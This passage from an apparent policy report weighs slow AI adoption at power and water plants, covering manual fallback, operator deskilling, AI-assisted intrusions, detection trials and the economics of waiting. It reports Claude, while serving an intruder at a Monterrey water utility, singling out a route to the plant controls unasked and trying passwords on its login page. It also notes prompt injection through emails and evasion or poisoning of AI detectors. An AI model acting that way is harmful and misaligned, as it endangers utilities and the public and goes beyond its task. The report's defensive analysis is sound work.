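If Japanese utilities do have a lower rate of damaging attacks, it could have other causes, such as unusual local software, the language barrier or attackers' political priorities. Comparing Japanese plants that kept analogue controls with similar ones that replaced them would be more informative, but no such study seems to have been published. The claim is plausible for individual pieces of equipment but unproven for the country.

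### Can plants still run by hand?

A manual fallback is useful only if it still works, and many companies don't know whether theirs does. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners. Only 15% said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours without central control systems. Another 34% said they were partly capable of it, 40% did not know, and the remaining 11% presumably could not.

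Real incidents can last much longer than 48 hours. The British generator was offline for four days and Colonial's pipeline for five, while the Ukrainian companies were still operating breakers by hand two months later. In the 2025 survey, 19% of incidents took more than a month to fix.

Security executives were far more confident. Every one who answered expected the plant to keep running if attackers took over the whole office network. About 38% thought it could run indefinitely on isolated control systems, and 62% thought it could run temporarily with manual controls.

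The contrast is weaker than it looks because the two groups answered different questions. Executives were asked about losing the office network, which may leave a plant's control systems working, while practitioners had to imagine losing central control as well. Executives who expected to manage "temporarily" may also have had only a day in mind. There were also fewer executives, and SANS advises caution about their answers.

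The practitioners surveyed also may not be the people who would run the plant by hand. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes them as IT and security professionals, so some of the 40% who didn't know how long their plant could run manually may work for plants where the operators do know. Even so, a company whose security staff don't know this has a gap in its emergency plan.

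The companies' exercises are a further reason for doubt, because the people who would have to keep the process running during an attack may not take part. Executives said their discussion-based exercises required IT security staff in 83% of cases, but plant managers, engineers and operators in only 58%. Just 14% reported routine technical tests of their defences.

#### More incidents, or different respondents?

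In the same survey, 34% of organisations reported at least one cyber incident in their industrial systems during the past year, and 72% of the incidents caused downtime. Muncaster gives the previous year's rate as 22%, which makes the new rate about 1.5 times as high. Mirko Zorz gives the ratio as 1.7, which would imply a 2025 rate of 20%. In the 2025 announcement, the rate is only "more than one in five".

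The rise may be real, but the surveys don't measure it reliably. The 2025 survey had just over 330 respondents, fewer than half as many as the earlier one, and a change in who answered could explain part of the difference. Organisations that have recently had an incident may also be more willing to take part. Neither survey measures how often a given plant is attacked.

SANS Institute's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026) and Dragos' *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) acknowledge that both surveys had sponsors. Dragos sells protection for industrial networks and benefits when companies worry about attacks, which is a reason to be careful with the incident figures. The finding on manual operation is less obviously useful to a software vendor, because the remedy is mostly training and practice.

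Organisations that test their recovery plans seem to recover faster. Among those that tested their plans at least once a year and fully included industrial systems in them, 46% expected to restore their most important site within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. But these are predictions, and organisations that test their plans probably have more money and staff to begin with.

### How operators lose skill

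Automation can erode the skills operators need when it fails. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). When an automatic controller takes over the routine work, operators get less practice and gradually lose their feel for how the process responds. If the controller then fails or can't handle unusual conditions, someone who hasn't run the process manually for months has to take over when the work is hardest. Experienced operators can rely for a while on what they learned before automation, but their successors never had the chance to learn it.

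Some of the best measurements come from other professions. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to handle the controls had held up fairly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as tracking the plane's position and recognising a failed instrument.

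AI has produced a similar worry in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The study did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so differences between the patients in the two periods or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop, but it was large and appeared within months.

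Neither study measured plant operators, who do different work. If the pattern carries over, operators would remember how to turn a valve but get worse at deciding which one needs turning. Conventional automation already does much of the physical work, such as holding a boiler's water level. Advisory and monitoring AI would take over more of the diagnosis. A utility could therefore lose some of its ability to run without AI even if it never let a model control anything.

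Operators could avoid this loss by working regular shifts without the AI, or by writing down their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. Both take time, which managers who bought AI because they were short of staff may be reluctant to give. In the 2026 survey, a third of organisations were using AI or other automation to cope with staff shortages, and 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at serious risk. AI might preserve some of what those people know, but it would be less helpful in an emergency that required switching it off.

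### The "MacGyver Project"

The American electricity industry has a plan to keep its manual fallback so that it can run the grid without its digital systems. The plan is officially named Supplemental Operating Strategies, but people in the industry call it the "MacGyver Project", after a television hero who improvises his way out of trouble. Kauffman's *The ‘MacGyver Project’* summarises an interview about it with Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, which represents American electric companies.

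Part of the plan is to keep mechanical switches at substations, including "pistol grip" handles that let a worker open or close a circuit. Aaronson worries that companies could lose these as they modernise. He also points out that an intelligent attacker, unlike a storm, may falsify data so that operators no longer trust their sensors and controls.

The strategy fits what happened in Ukraine, where workers ended the blackout by operating switches by hand. It is also compatible with AI, since a company can install a model in its control room and still keep its manual switches. Keeping the switches is easier than making sure crews can use them in an emergency. Crews have to reach enough substations, communicate if the phones fail and know which circuits they can safely connect. Regular drills would show whether they can do this, and would give newer staff practice they no longer get from daily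 work.

Some equipment, unlike a breaker, can't usefully be operated by hand. A solar inverter, for example, has to follow the grid's voltage many times a second. As such equipment supplies more of the electricity, a grid that loses its digital controls will have fewer power sources to draw on. The practical fallback for this equipment is a simpler digital controller that works without outside connections, with a tested copy of its program stored offline.

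## Does slow adoption leave defenders behind attackers who use AI?

A plant that avoids AI can still face attackers who use it. In January 2026, an intruder with no apparent knowledge of industrial equipment used commercial AI models on the office network of a Mexican water utility, and one of the models found a possible route to the controls. The attempt failed, but critics of slow adoption expect more such attempts to succeed if attackers keep getting faster and defenders don't.

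### The Monterrey water utility

The utility serves the Monterrey area. The same intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's material and asked Dragos to help with the part concerning the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these artefacts, mostly AI-written attack scripts. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work, including planning and writing tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to analyse the data that came back.

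While surveying the office network for the intruder, Claude found a server that passed data between the plant and the office. The intruder had not asked for a way into the plant, but Claude identified the server as a possible route to the controls and rated it an important target. It then tried many passwords on the server's login page. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the control systems by another route.

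Dragos saw no new techniques. AI mainly saved time and made up for missing knowledge. It cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours, and it identified the link to the plant within hours of gaining access to the office network. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from the water industry's centre for sharing security information, adds that more attackers could now target plants.

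One failed attempt is weak evidence of how much time AI saves attackers, since nobody ran the same intrusion without it. It is better evidence about exposure, because a utility that used no AI but had the same server on its office network would have been just as easy to find.

### Faster attacks on old weaknesses

NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (August 2026) describes attackers who used AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers in American factories, energy companies, waterworks and chemical plants. The scripts looked like ordinary monitoring software but could both read and change a controller's settings. Some of the targeted Siemens models serve as safety controllers. The five US agencies reported no damage, but they judged that the attackers were exploring and preparing for later disruption.

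The agencies said AI had dramatically reduced the skill and time that such tools require. But the weaknesses were old ones: controllers that anyone could reach from the internet, missing patches and poor passwords. The agencies added that owners who rely on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed.

Attackers also began using "agentic offensive frameworks", software in which AI agents carry out several stages of a break-in. Security testers built many of these tools for authorised work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in such attacks since September but found that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel", according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The tools let a typical attacker work faster, more persistently, on a larger scale and at a lower cost, but added no new capability.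 This is close to what the NCSC had forecast for the period to 2027.

American officials found much the same. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) refers to "numerous" incidents, some of them at critical infrastructure organisations. It concludes that the AI tools don't change attackers' tactics or the flaws they target. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

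On 5 December the FBI published a notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), about attacks using AI, which US agencies now call "super intelligence". It reports that campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. AI agents can quickly combine several minor security mistakes to gain administrator access. But the notice mostly concerns logins, web applications and cloud services, and attacking a power company's website is very different from attacking its turbines. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, notes that the FBI did not name the government agencies targeted.

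There is still no well-documented case of attackers using AI to disrupt a physical process. The NCSC expects that to change, and the headline of its *Cyber chief* (November 2026) predicts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure "within two years".

### A test against a hardened network

A recent test makes it less certain that a plant can stay fairly safe from AI attacks by fixing familiar weaknesses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Despite the name, the fictional company does commercial research and has no power station. AISI gave the network strong protections and did not deliberately include a route for an attacker to find.

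AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. It was only in April that AISI reported the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network.

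The test favoured the attacker in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no human or AI was there to respond to alerts. A router error let the models appear to be inside the network from the start and so skip an intended stage, though real networks contain errors like this too. The test ended with control of office-type computers, so the models didn't have to get into a plant's systems or understand how a plant works.

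Evidence about industrial systems is weaker. Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*, a second-hand account, reports that in May Claude Mythos completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in about three of ten attempts. Even if that is right, a real plant would have its own equipment and quirks, and an operator might notice something odd.

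### "The Deferral Trap"

David Mussington, who used to lead infrastructure security at CISA, argues in *The Deferral Trap* that waiting to adopt AI is no longer the cautious choice. The think tank ICIT dates the paper 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic said it would withhold Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. SC Media's *The deferral trap* summarises the argument as three premises, each a reason why the harm from waiting grows over time.

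Attackers adopt a useful tool as soon as it gives them an advantage, with no procurement review or committee to satisfy, so an institution that doesn't change falls behind. The events of 2026 support the claim about attackers, but defenders don't necessarily need the same tool. If attackers use AI to find exposed controllers more quickly, the best response may be to take the controllers off the internet. Fast adoption by attackers therefore justifies adopting AI only for tasks where it defends better than the alternatives.

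Staff learn to judge an AI system's output, notice its failures and design proper oversight by working with it, so a utility that waits five years will still have beginners when it starts. This seems right, and it is the most persuasive part of the case, because a utility can't gain that experience quickly after an attack. But the experience has to match the job. A security team that spends two years checking an AI's intrusion alerts will learn a lot about false alarms but very little about whether a model should control a boiler. Utilities could also learn from each other's trials, although the channels for sharing what they learn are poor.

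**Absent institutions don't shape standards.** Governments, vendors and early adopters are writing the rules for AI in infrastructure now, and organisations that don't take part leave the work to them. Utilities can have some influence without buying anything, by commenting on draft rules and refusing products. But a utility that has run a trial can point to what went wrong instead of relying on the vendor's account. This premise is a reason for a few utilities of each kind to run trials, but not for all of them to do so.

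Mussington recommends "governed adoption" rather than rushing. Under this approach, people must exercise judgment before anyone acts on an important output, analysts can trace each claim to its source, sensitive data stay under the institution's control, and independent records survive changes of staff or system. The requirement for human judgment rules out most closed-loop AI. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument and still want plants to be slow to let AI control equipment.

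The paper's examples are weaker than its premises. SC Media lists two Chinese-linked campaigns, one inside American infrastructure and one inside telephone networks, as well as Iranian-linked attacks on industrial controllers and the arrival of Mythos. These are good evidence that the danger is serious, but none shows a defensive AI stopping an attack that ordinary measures would have missed.

### The race to the controls

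Breaking into an office network doesn't stop a pump. The intruder still has to find a route to the controls and learn how to use them, and the defenders can win by shutting the intruder out first. Let A be the time the intruder needs from entry to reaching the controls, D the time until the defenders notice, and C the time they then need to contain the intrusion. The defenders win if

D + C < A

AI shortens the time attackers need between breaking into a system and causing damage. Without AI, that time could be very long, and the attackers who hit Ukraine's power grid in 2015 seem to have spent months preparing. A company that took weeks to notice an intruder might still have had time to act.

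Zero Energy reports a measured time of 15.4 hours, although for a different goal. If an intruder needed the same time to get from a plant's office network to its controls, and broke in at 6 p.m. on a Friday, they would reach the controls at 9:24 on Saturday morning. Staff who read security alerts only during office hours would find out at 8 a.m. on Monday, almost two days later.

The table assumes that monitoring software normally raises an alert one hour after the break-in and that staff need two hours to contain an intruder. All the figures except the 15.4 hours are invented.

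| Defence | Intruder needs | Defenders need | Who gets there first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alert, read on Monday | 15.4 hours | 64 hours | The intruder |
| AI alert after six minutes, read on Monday | 15.4 hours | 64 hours | The intruder |
| Ordinary alert, staff on call | 15.4 hours | 3 hours | The defenders |
| Ordinary alert, read on Monday, with a barrier that takes three more days to cross | 87.4 hours | 64 hours | The defenders |

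Faster detection by AI would not help in this example, because the alert sits unread all weekend. A duty rota or a better barrier between the office and the plant would stop the intruder without AI. AI would matter more if the ordinary software missed the intruder or raised so many alerts that the person on call could not tell which one was urgent.

Defenders can also shorten C by automating the first response. The FBI recommends automating basic steps, such as cancelling a stolen login or isolating an affected computer, and having staff review them afterwards. In its alert of 30 November, CISA instead asks for named people with authority to take containment steps that the organisation has already approved and tested.

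The sensible place for an automatic cut-off is the boundary between the office and plant networks, and engineers can build one with a fixed rule. Cutting that link should leave the boiler's control loop running, provided the plant can do without its order data for a while. Disconnecting the operators' screens or a controller could cause the disruption the attacker wanted.

### Flaws found faster than plants can patch them

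Attackers and defenders are also racing to find flaws in software. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it started Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies access to the model so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had an equally capable model. By then, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser, according to Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory.

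Plants run some of that software, mostly on operators' screens and engineers' workstations. They patch it slowly because they have to test each update and plan an outage for it. Meanwhile, the flaw is public, and the patch can help a skilled attacker work out what it corrects.

The average number of known but unpatched flaws equals the rate at which people find flaws multiplied by the average wait for a patch. Suppose researchers find four serious flaws a year in a plant's software, and the plant patches once a year, so a flaw waits six months on average. The plant then has an average of two unpatched flaws. If AI raises the rate to 20 a year and the plant still patches once a year, the average rises to ten. To get back to two, the plant would have to cut the average wait to about five weeks.

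The rate at which software flaws are found and fixed does seem to be rising. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers flaws that had stayed hidden for years. In November, the agency's chief executive said that large vendors were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. That fits the agency's later finding that the AI-assisted attacks of the autumn relied on old weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones.

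Project Glasswing helps a plant only if a vendor finds the flaw, writes a patch and supports the version the plant runs. Some plants use systems that vendors stopped patching years ago. The project could leave those plants slightly worse off if it leads to the publication of flaws that nobody will fix.

However, a plant can benefit from the project without adopting AI, because the vendor uses the model and sends the plant an ordinary patch. An AI assistant might help the plant's engineers decide which patches matter most, but they would still have to shut down the boiler to install them.

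The head start may also have been short. Another ICIT paper divides an AI-assisted attack into four layers and argues that models anyone can download already cover the first three, or could with little extra work. If so, withholding one model slows attackers less than it appears to, and a plant that patches once a year would be relying on a delay that may not exist.

### Do ordinary defences still work?

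The officials who reported the rise in AI-assisted attacks mostly recommended familiar measures. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. In its alert, CISA asks organisations to take systems off the internet, patch them, strengthen logins, limit what each account can do and segment their networks. None of this requires AI, and a plant that hasn't taken these steps would probably gain more from them than from buying an AI product.

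Segmentation is particularly valuable against a fast attacker. If a firewall lets only two approved computers communicate with the controllers, an AI has the same narrow opening as a person, however many other routes it tries. A one-way gateway leaves no opening toward the controllers. At Monterrey, by contrast, the last known obstacle was a login page with a single password, which held, although few engineers would choose to rely on it.

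The official view has a bias that is hard to remove, because agencies learn only about attacks that someone noticed. Careless organisations probably suffer more of these. An AI that quietly got past good defences would be less likely to appear in the statistics. The Zero Energy result suggests this could happen, at least where nobody is watching.

Dragos draws a similar conclusion from Monterrey. It expects prevention alone to become less effective as models improve, and wants plants to monitor their control networks for intruders who get through. Dragos sells products for that purpose, but the five agencies that wrote the Siemens advisory also want owners to do this monitoring. Their advice is sound, because if any barrier can fail, a plant needs a way to detect the failure.

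Monitoring doesn't have to involve AI either. The agencies suggest looking for connections to a controller from a computer that engineers don't use, for changes outside maintenance hours and for changes with no work order. An ordinary program can check for all of these. Fixed rules work better on control networks than on office networks because control networks carry much the same messages between the same machines every day. AI monitoring is therefore worth its cost and risks to a plant only if it detects enough that fixed rules would miss.

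### Defensive AI as a way in

Any new security product gives attackers something else to attack, and AI products have some weaknesses of their own. For example, the FBI's notice describes how an attacker can hide instructions in the emails, invoices or customers' messages that an AI tool reads, and get the tool to follow them. The bureau therefore wants organisations to build such tools so that they cannot make payments, alter records or change system settings until a person approves.

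This is compatible with its advice to automate containment if the automatic step is narrow and fixed. If an attacker misled an AI agent with general permission to defend the network, the agent could do much more than a rule that only cancels a login after a certain alarm.

Attackers can also attack the detector. Industrial News' *CISA sets AI red lines for OT* lists poisoned training data and evasion among the risks in the allied guidance of December 2025. Evasion means disguising hostile activity so that the model classifies it as normal. An attacker who buys the same product could test disguises against it until one works, and that disguise might then work at every plant that relies on the product. Fixed rules have a similar weakness, but engineers can read a rule and see what it misses.

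The connection an AI product needs may be the largest risk. The same guidance warns about wider links between office, cloud and plant. A detector that sends control traffic to a vendor's cloud service creates a new route out of the plant, and possibly one in. ISMS.online's *Where AI Threats Are Heading and What to Do About Them* reports the NCSC's broader assessment that growing use of AI by infrastructure operators will significantly increase the number of ways in for attackers.

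Monitoring tools can also give attackers cover. The Siemens attackers disguised their scripts as monitoring tools, and this disguise works best at a plant where real ones regularly query the controllers. A product that only listens to existing traffic gives attackers less cover, because any program that starts querying a controller then stands out.

These risks are reasons to be selective about defensive AI. Conventional security software carries some of them too, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, and going without protection is also risky.

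### Does AI detection work in plants?

Measured results on how well AI detects threats in working plants are scarce. About a third of the companies in this year's Takepoint survey reported using AI for this purpose, but that doesn't show that it works. A useful trial would report how many intrusions the AI caught, how soon, how many false alarms it raised, and how fixed rules performed on the same data.

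The most detailed public results come from test sites. Researchers in Singapore built a small working water treatment plant, recorded it for seven days of normal running and then attacked it 36 times over four days. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, trained a neural network on the normal days and tested it on the other four. It was right about 98% of the time when it flagged a moment as abnormal, but it flagged only about 68% of the moments when an attack was under way. A simpler statistical method did almost as well overall.

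The 98% figure would not hold at a real plant, because attacks filled about 12% of the test period. The two percentages imply a false alarm rate of about 0.16% of normal readings. At one reading a second, that is about 140 seconds of false alarms a day. If they came in two or three clusters, an operator could check each one. But if nobody attacked the plant for ten years, every alarm in that time would be false, and staff might well stop checking.

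Later results need careful reading because many researchers score an attack as fully detected if the model flags any single moment of it. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that random guesses can match leading methods under that rule. A high score for an industrial detector may therefore mean very little unless the vendor explains how it counted detections.

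American nuclear researchers are working with more realistic equipment. Blakely, Li and colleagues evaluated AI methods on operating data from METL, a test loop for advanced reactor technology, in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025). They were interested in attackers who manipulate the process while avoiding the usual office security tools. The NRC has also published an experiment on whether machine learning can characterise cyber events in a nuclear system. That would help with a common problem in real attacks, which is that staff at first blame something other than an attacker, as they did in both the Triton and Polish cases. Experiments like these can show that a method is feasible, but not how it would perform after three years of worn sensors, new pumps and changing staff.

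The robotics security company Alias Robotics entered its own AI in an industrial security competition, and its paper *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025* says that the AI completed 32 of 34 challenges within a day. This is a vendor's account of set puzzles with known answers, so it is better evidence of skill at analysis than of reliability in monitoring live systems. NLR, a US energy laboratory, has a tool for detecting attacks on grids with hydropower and other small generators, and is developing another that uses AI to test industrial networks for weaknesses.

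The evidence justifies trials of AI monitoring, but it is too thin to show that plants without it are already much less safe. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of intrusions at similar plants with and without AI monitoring.

### AI that only watches

Most of the case against closed-loop AI doesn't apply to AI that only watches a network. A network switch can send a copy of the plant's traffic to a separate computer, where a model looks for signs of an intruder and alerts a person. If the copy travels through a one-way gateway, the model physically cannot send anything back. A faulty update could make it miss an intruder or raise many false alarms, but it would not change how the boiler runs.

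This greatly reduces the danger of a common-mode failure. Even if one flawed model watched the networks of every power station on a grid, the flaw alone would not cause an outage. An attacker would still have to exploit it, and the stations would still have their passwords, barriers and safety systems.

| What the AI is allowed to do | What a shared fault could do at many plants |
|---|---|
| Read a copy of network traffic | Miss the same intruder, or raise false alarms |
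| Cancel logins or cut the link to the office | Lock out staff and contractors, with the process still running |
| Disconnect controllers or screens | Stop equipment or leave operators unable to see it |
| Change the settings of equipment | Trip the equipment or damage it |

Slow adoption therefore adds much less safety for monitoring than for control. It also gives up more benefit, because monitoring is where AI is most likely to help against a fast intruder and where staff can gain experience at little physical risk. The firebreak argument still applies in a weaker form, since plants that all use one detector will miss the same attacks. A plant can limit that problem by keeping its fixed rules running alongside the AI.

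Some harm can still reach the process through people. An operator might shut down a healthy plant because of a false alarm, and several might do so if the same alarm appeared at thirty plants on the same morning. A team that trusts its AI may also stop looking for intruders itself. A plant can reduce the risk of a needless shutdown by requiring a second sign of trouble, such as a mechanical gauge reading, before anyone stops the process because of a security alert.

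The harder problem is keeping a monitoring system from gaining the ability to act. Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of defensive AI agents that detect and contain attacks in real time, and faster attacks will make such agents attractive. An agent that isolates the wrong laptop in an office is a nuisance, but one that can disconnect a controller in a plant is close to closed-loop AI, even if the operator bought it as a security tool. A vendor could also add an automatic response in a later update, and a busy utility might accept it without much thought. A one-way gateway guards against this better than a software setting, because no update can make the hardware carry a command back to the plant.

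## What does waiting gain, and what does it cost?

A plant that delays buying an AI product gives up any savings the product would have brought in the meantime, but is more likely to avoid a bad purchase. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how quickly other users find the product's faults and how hard the product would be to remove later.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is considering a model that would adjust set points in its power stations. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious hidden fault, which would cost the company $200 million. If the company buys the model today, its expected loss from the fault is $20 million.

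Other companies already use the model. If the fault exists, they will reveal it at a rate of 0.5 a year, or after two years on average, and the company will then buy something else. The chance that a fault stays hidden for t years is e^(−0.5t), where e is about 2.718, so

expected loss after waiting t years = $20 million × e^(−0.5t)

After three years, the chance is about 22% and the expected loss is about $4.5 million. Waiting has cut the expected loss by $15.5 million, or about $5.2 million per year. If the AI is worth more than that to the company each year, buying it now is better than waiting three years.

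| Years of waiting | Expected loss that remains | Saved by the latest year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.0 million | |
| 1 | $12.1 million | $7.9 million |
| 2 | $7.4 million | $4.8 million |
| 3 | $4.5 million | $2.9 million |
| 4 | $2.7 million | $1.8 million |
| 5 | $1.6 million | $1.1 million |

Each extra year of waiting saves less than the one before, so a short wait can be better than either buying today or waiting much longer. If the AI is worth $5 million a year, a company that waits 17 months comes out about $3.1 million ahead of one that buys today, while one that waits three years comes out only about $0.5 million ahead. If the AI is worth $10 million a year or more, buying today is best.

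All these figures are invented, and they count only the company's own losses. If the fault also caused a blackout that cost the public another $1.8 billion, the total loss would be ten times as large, and a three-year wait would be worthwhile for society unless the AI was worth more than about $52 million a year. The company has little reason to count the public's losses, and it may also ignore the public benefits of buying sooner, such as cleaner air.

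### When the lessons expire

The example assumes that the product stays the same while the company waits. Suppose the vendor replaces the model every year with a newly trained one whose faults are unrelated to the old one's. After three years, the company has learned about three models that are no longer sold, but this doesn't help it predict the faults of the one it is about to buy. Its expected loss is still $20 million, and it has missed three years of benefits.

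It could stay one version behind, if the vendor still supports the older version. Other users would then have had a year to find the faults, which would lower the expected loss to $12.1 million. Waiting longer would not help, because no version gets more than a year of use before the next one arrives.

Most products probably fall somewhere between these cases. Some faults belong to one version, while others persist across versions, such as those caused by how the product connects to the controllers or how many alarms it sends to a tired operator. If half of the $20 million comes from lasting faults, waiting three years cuts that half from $10 million to $2.2 million and doesn't change the other half. This saves about $7.8 million, so waiting three years pays only if the AI is worth less than about $2.6 million a year.

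Waiting therefore helps more with products that change slowly. A vendor might train a small model for one type of pump and leave it unchanged for years, so experience with it accumulates. An assistant built on a general-purpose language model may change several times a year. A plant can ask for a frozen version, but it then keeps any flaws that the vendor fixes in later versions.

The benefit of waiting also depends mostly on other companies using the model first. If only half as many did and the rate of discovery fell to 0.25 a year, three years of waiting would save $10.6 million instead of $15.5 million. If a government persuaded every company to wait, nobody would discover anything, and waiting would lose its main benefit.

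### Lock-in

An even more important assumption in the example is that a company buying today will suffer the full loss, even if other users find the fault next month. That is realistic for equipment the company can't easily change but wrong for software that an engineer can switch off in an afternoon.

If the company can remove the fault as soon as anyone finds it, it loses $200 million only if the fault strikes its own plants before other users reveal it. If the fault would strike those plants at a rate of 0.05 a year, the chance of that is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. The expected loss from buying today drops from $20 million to $1.8 million, and a three-year wait saves only about $1.4 million. Waiting that long is then worthwhile only if the AI is worth less than about half a million dollars a year, roughly a tenth of the original figure.

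Much of the case for waiting is therefore about avoiding lock-in. Controllers, like Germany's solar inverters, are slow and costly to replace. An AI product can also lock a plant in if staff forget how to run the process without it, or if the vendor stores years of readings in a format that no competitor can use.

The sociologist David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Waiting is one response, since it lets a plant learn before it commits. Collingridge favoured decisions that people can correct later. For a plant, that could mean trying a model on one boiler out of six, keeping the old controller wired in, and signing a short contract.

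Waiting can also make it harder to adopt AI later. A plant that replaces its controllers this year with ones that can't export their readings may be unable to add AI monitoring until the next replacement. It could avoid this by buying suitable sensors and controllers now, even if it has no plans to use AI.

### The engineering pace

Robert Lee, who heads Dragos, argues that plants should keep their usual engineering pace when they introduce AI. An engineer who changes a control loop normally works out what could go wrong, tests the change away from the live process, installs it during a planned outage and keeps a way to undo it. Any of these steps can expose a fault before it does harm, even if the fault has not already harmed another company.

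In the worked example, suppose six months of testing has a 60% chance of finding the fault if it exists. Testing then cuts the expected loss from $20 million to $8 million. Waiting six months without testing cuts it to $15.6 million, and the company would have to wait nearly two years to get the same reduction as testing. Testing still works when the vendor replaces the model every year, though the company has to repeat it for each version.

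Tests find the faults that engineers think to look for, but they can miss others. A model that fails only in a hard frost, for example, may pass every test in a mild spring. The engineering pace also includes plenty of time when no engineering gets done, as when a model sits untouched for two years until the next planned outage.

### Using the time

Policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar distinction between having time and using it in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts from the fact that a given AI ability gets cheaper over time. The first model that could help a novice hack a power grid might need a world-class computing cluster, but a couple of years later, a model with the same ability might run on a good laptop. Toner calls the time between the two an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do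 and can prepare for it.

Toner suggests using that period to teach infrastructure operators about the coming attacks, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. Better forecasts can start the buffer earlier, and modest limits on the release of new models can extend it. Toner doesn't think governments could permanently keep a dangerous ability from spreading, and warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast or if operators prove very hard to change.

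Toner's idea of a buffer applies only partly to slow adoption. In both cases, the value of the time depends on how people use it. But Toner's buffer ends when attackers get the ability, regardless of what plants do, whereas a plant that delays adoption decides when the delay ends. Defenders in Toner's case also know roughly what is coming. A plant that waits for news of a hidden fault can't prepare for that fault, because nobody has found it yet.

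The two kinds of delay can work against each other. If a utility hears that attackers will have a new ability in a year, but it needs four years to replace its exposed controllers, the buffer will run out three years before the utility finishes replacing them.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability at a given level of diffusion, meaning its spread through society. Going without AI changes the level of diffusion, so it isn't adaptation under this definition. Keeping manual switches and practising a return to the old controller are adaptation, and a plant can do both whether it adopts AI early or late.

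### "AI as Normal Technology"

How fast users can learn about AI in dangerous work is also central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its economic effects to take decades. New methods may appear suddenly, but companies then have to turn them into products, and users have to reorganise their work. Electric motors did little for factories' productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

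Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads especially slowly in safety-critical work. Developers improve a product by watching people use it, but where mistakes are dangerous, they can expand its use only in small steps. A game-playing program can go through this cycle of use and improvement in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades.

Testing before release is no substitute for that experience. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis in hospital patients seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. A model that predicts pump failures could go wrong in the same way if it learned from records in which a technician had already ordered the spare part.

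Most of the evidence that AI spreads slowly concerns decisions about people. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of predictive models, in areas such as criminal justice, insurance and child protection, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. None of these uses was in a power station, but the apparent scarcity of closed-loop AI in plants fits that pattern.

#### Why promote diffusion as well?

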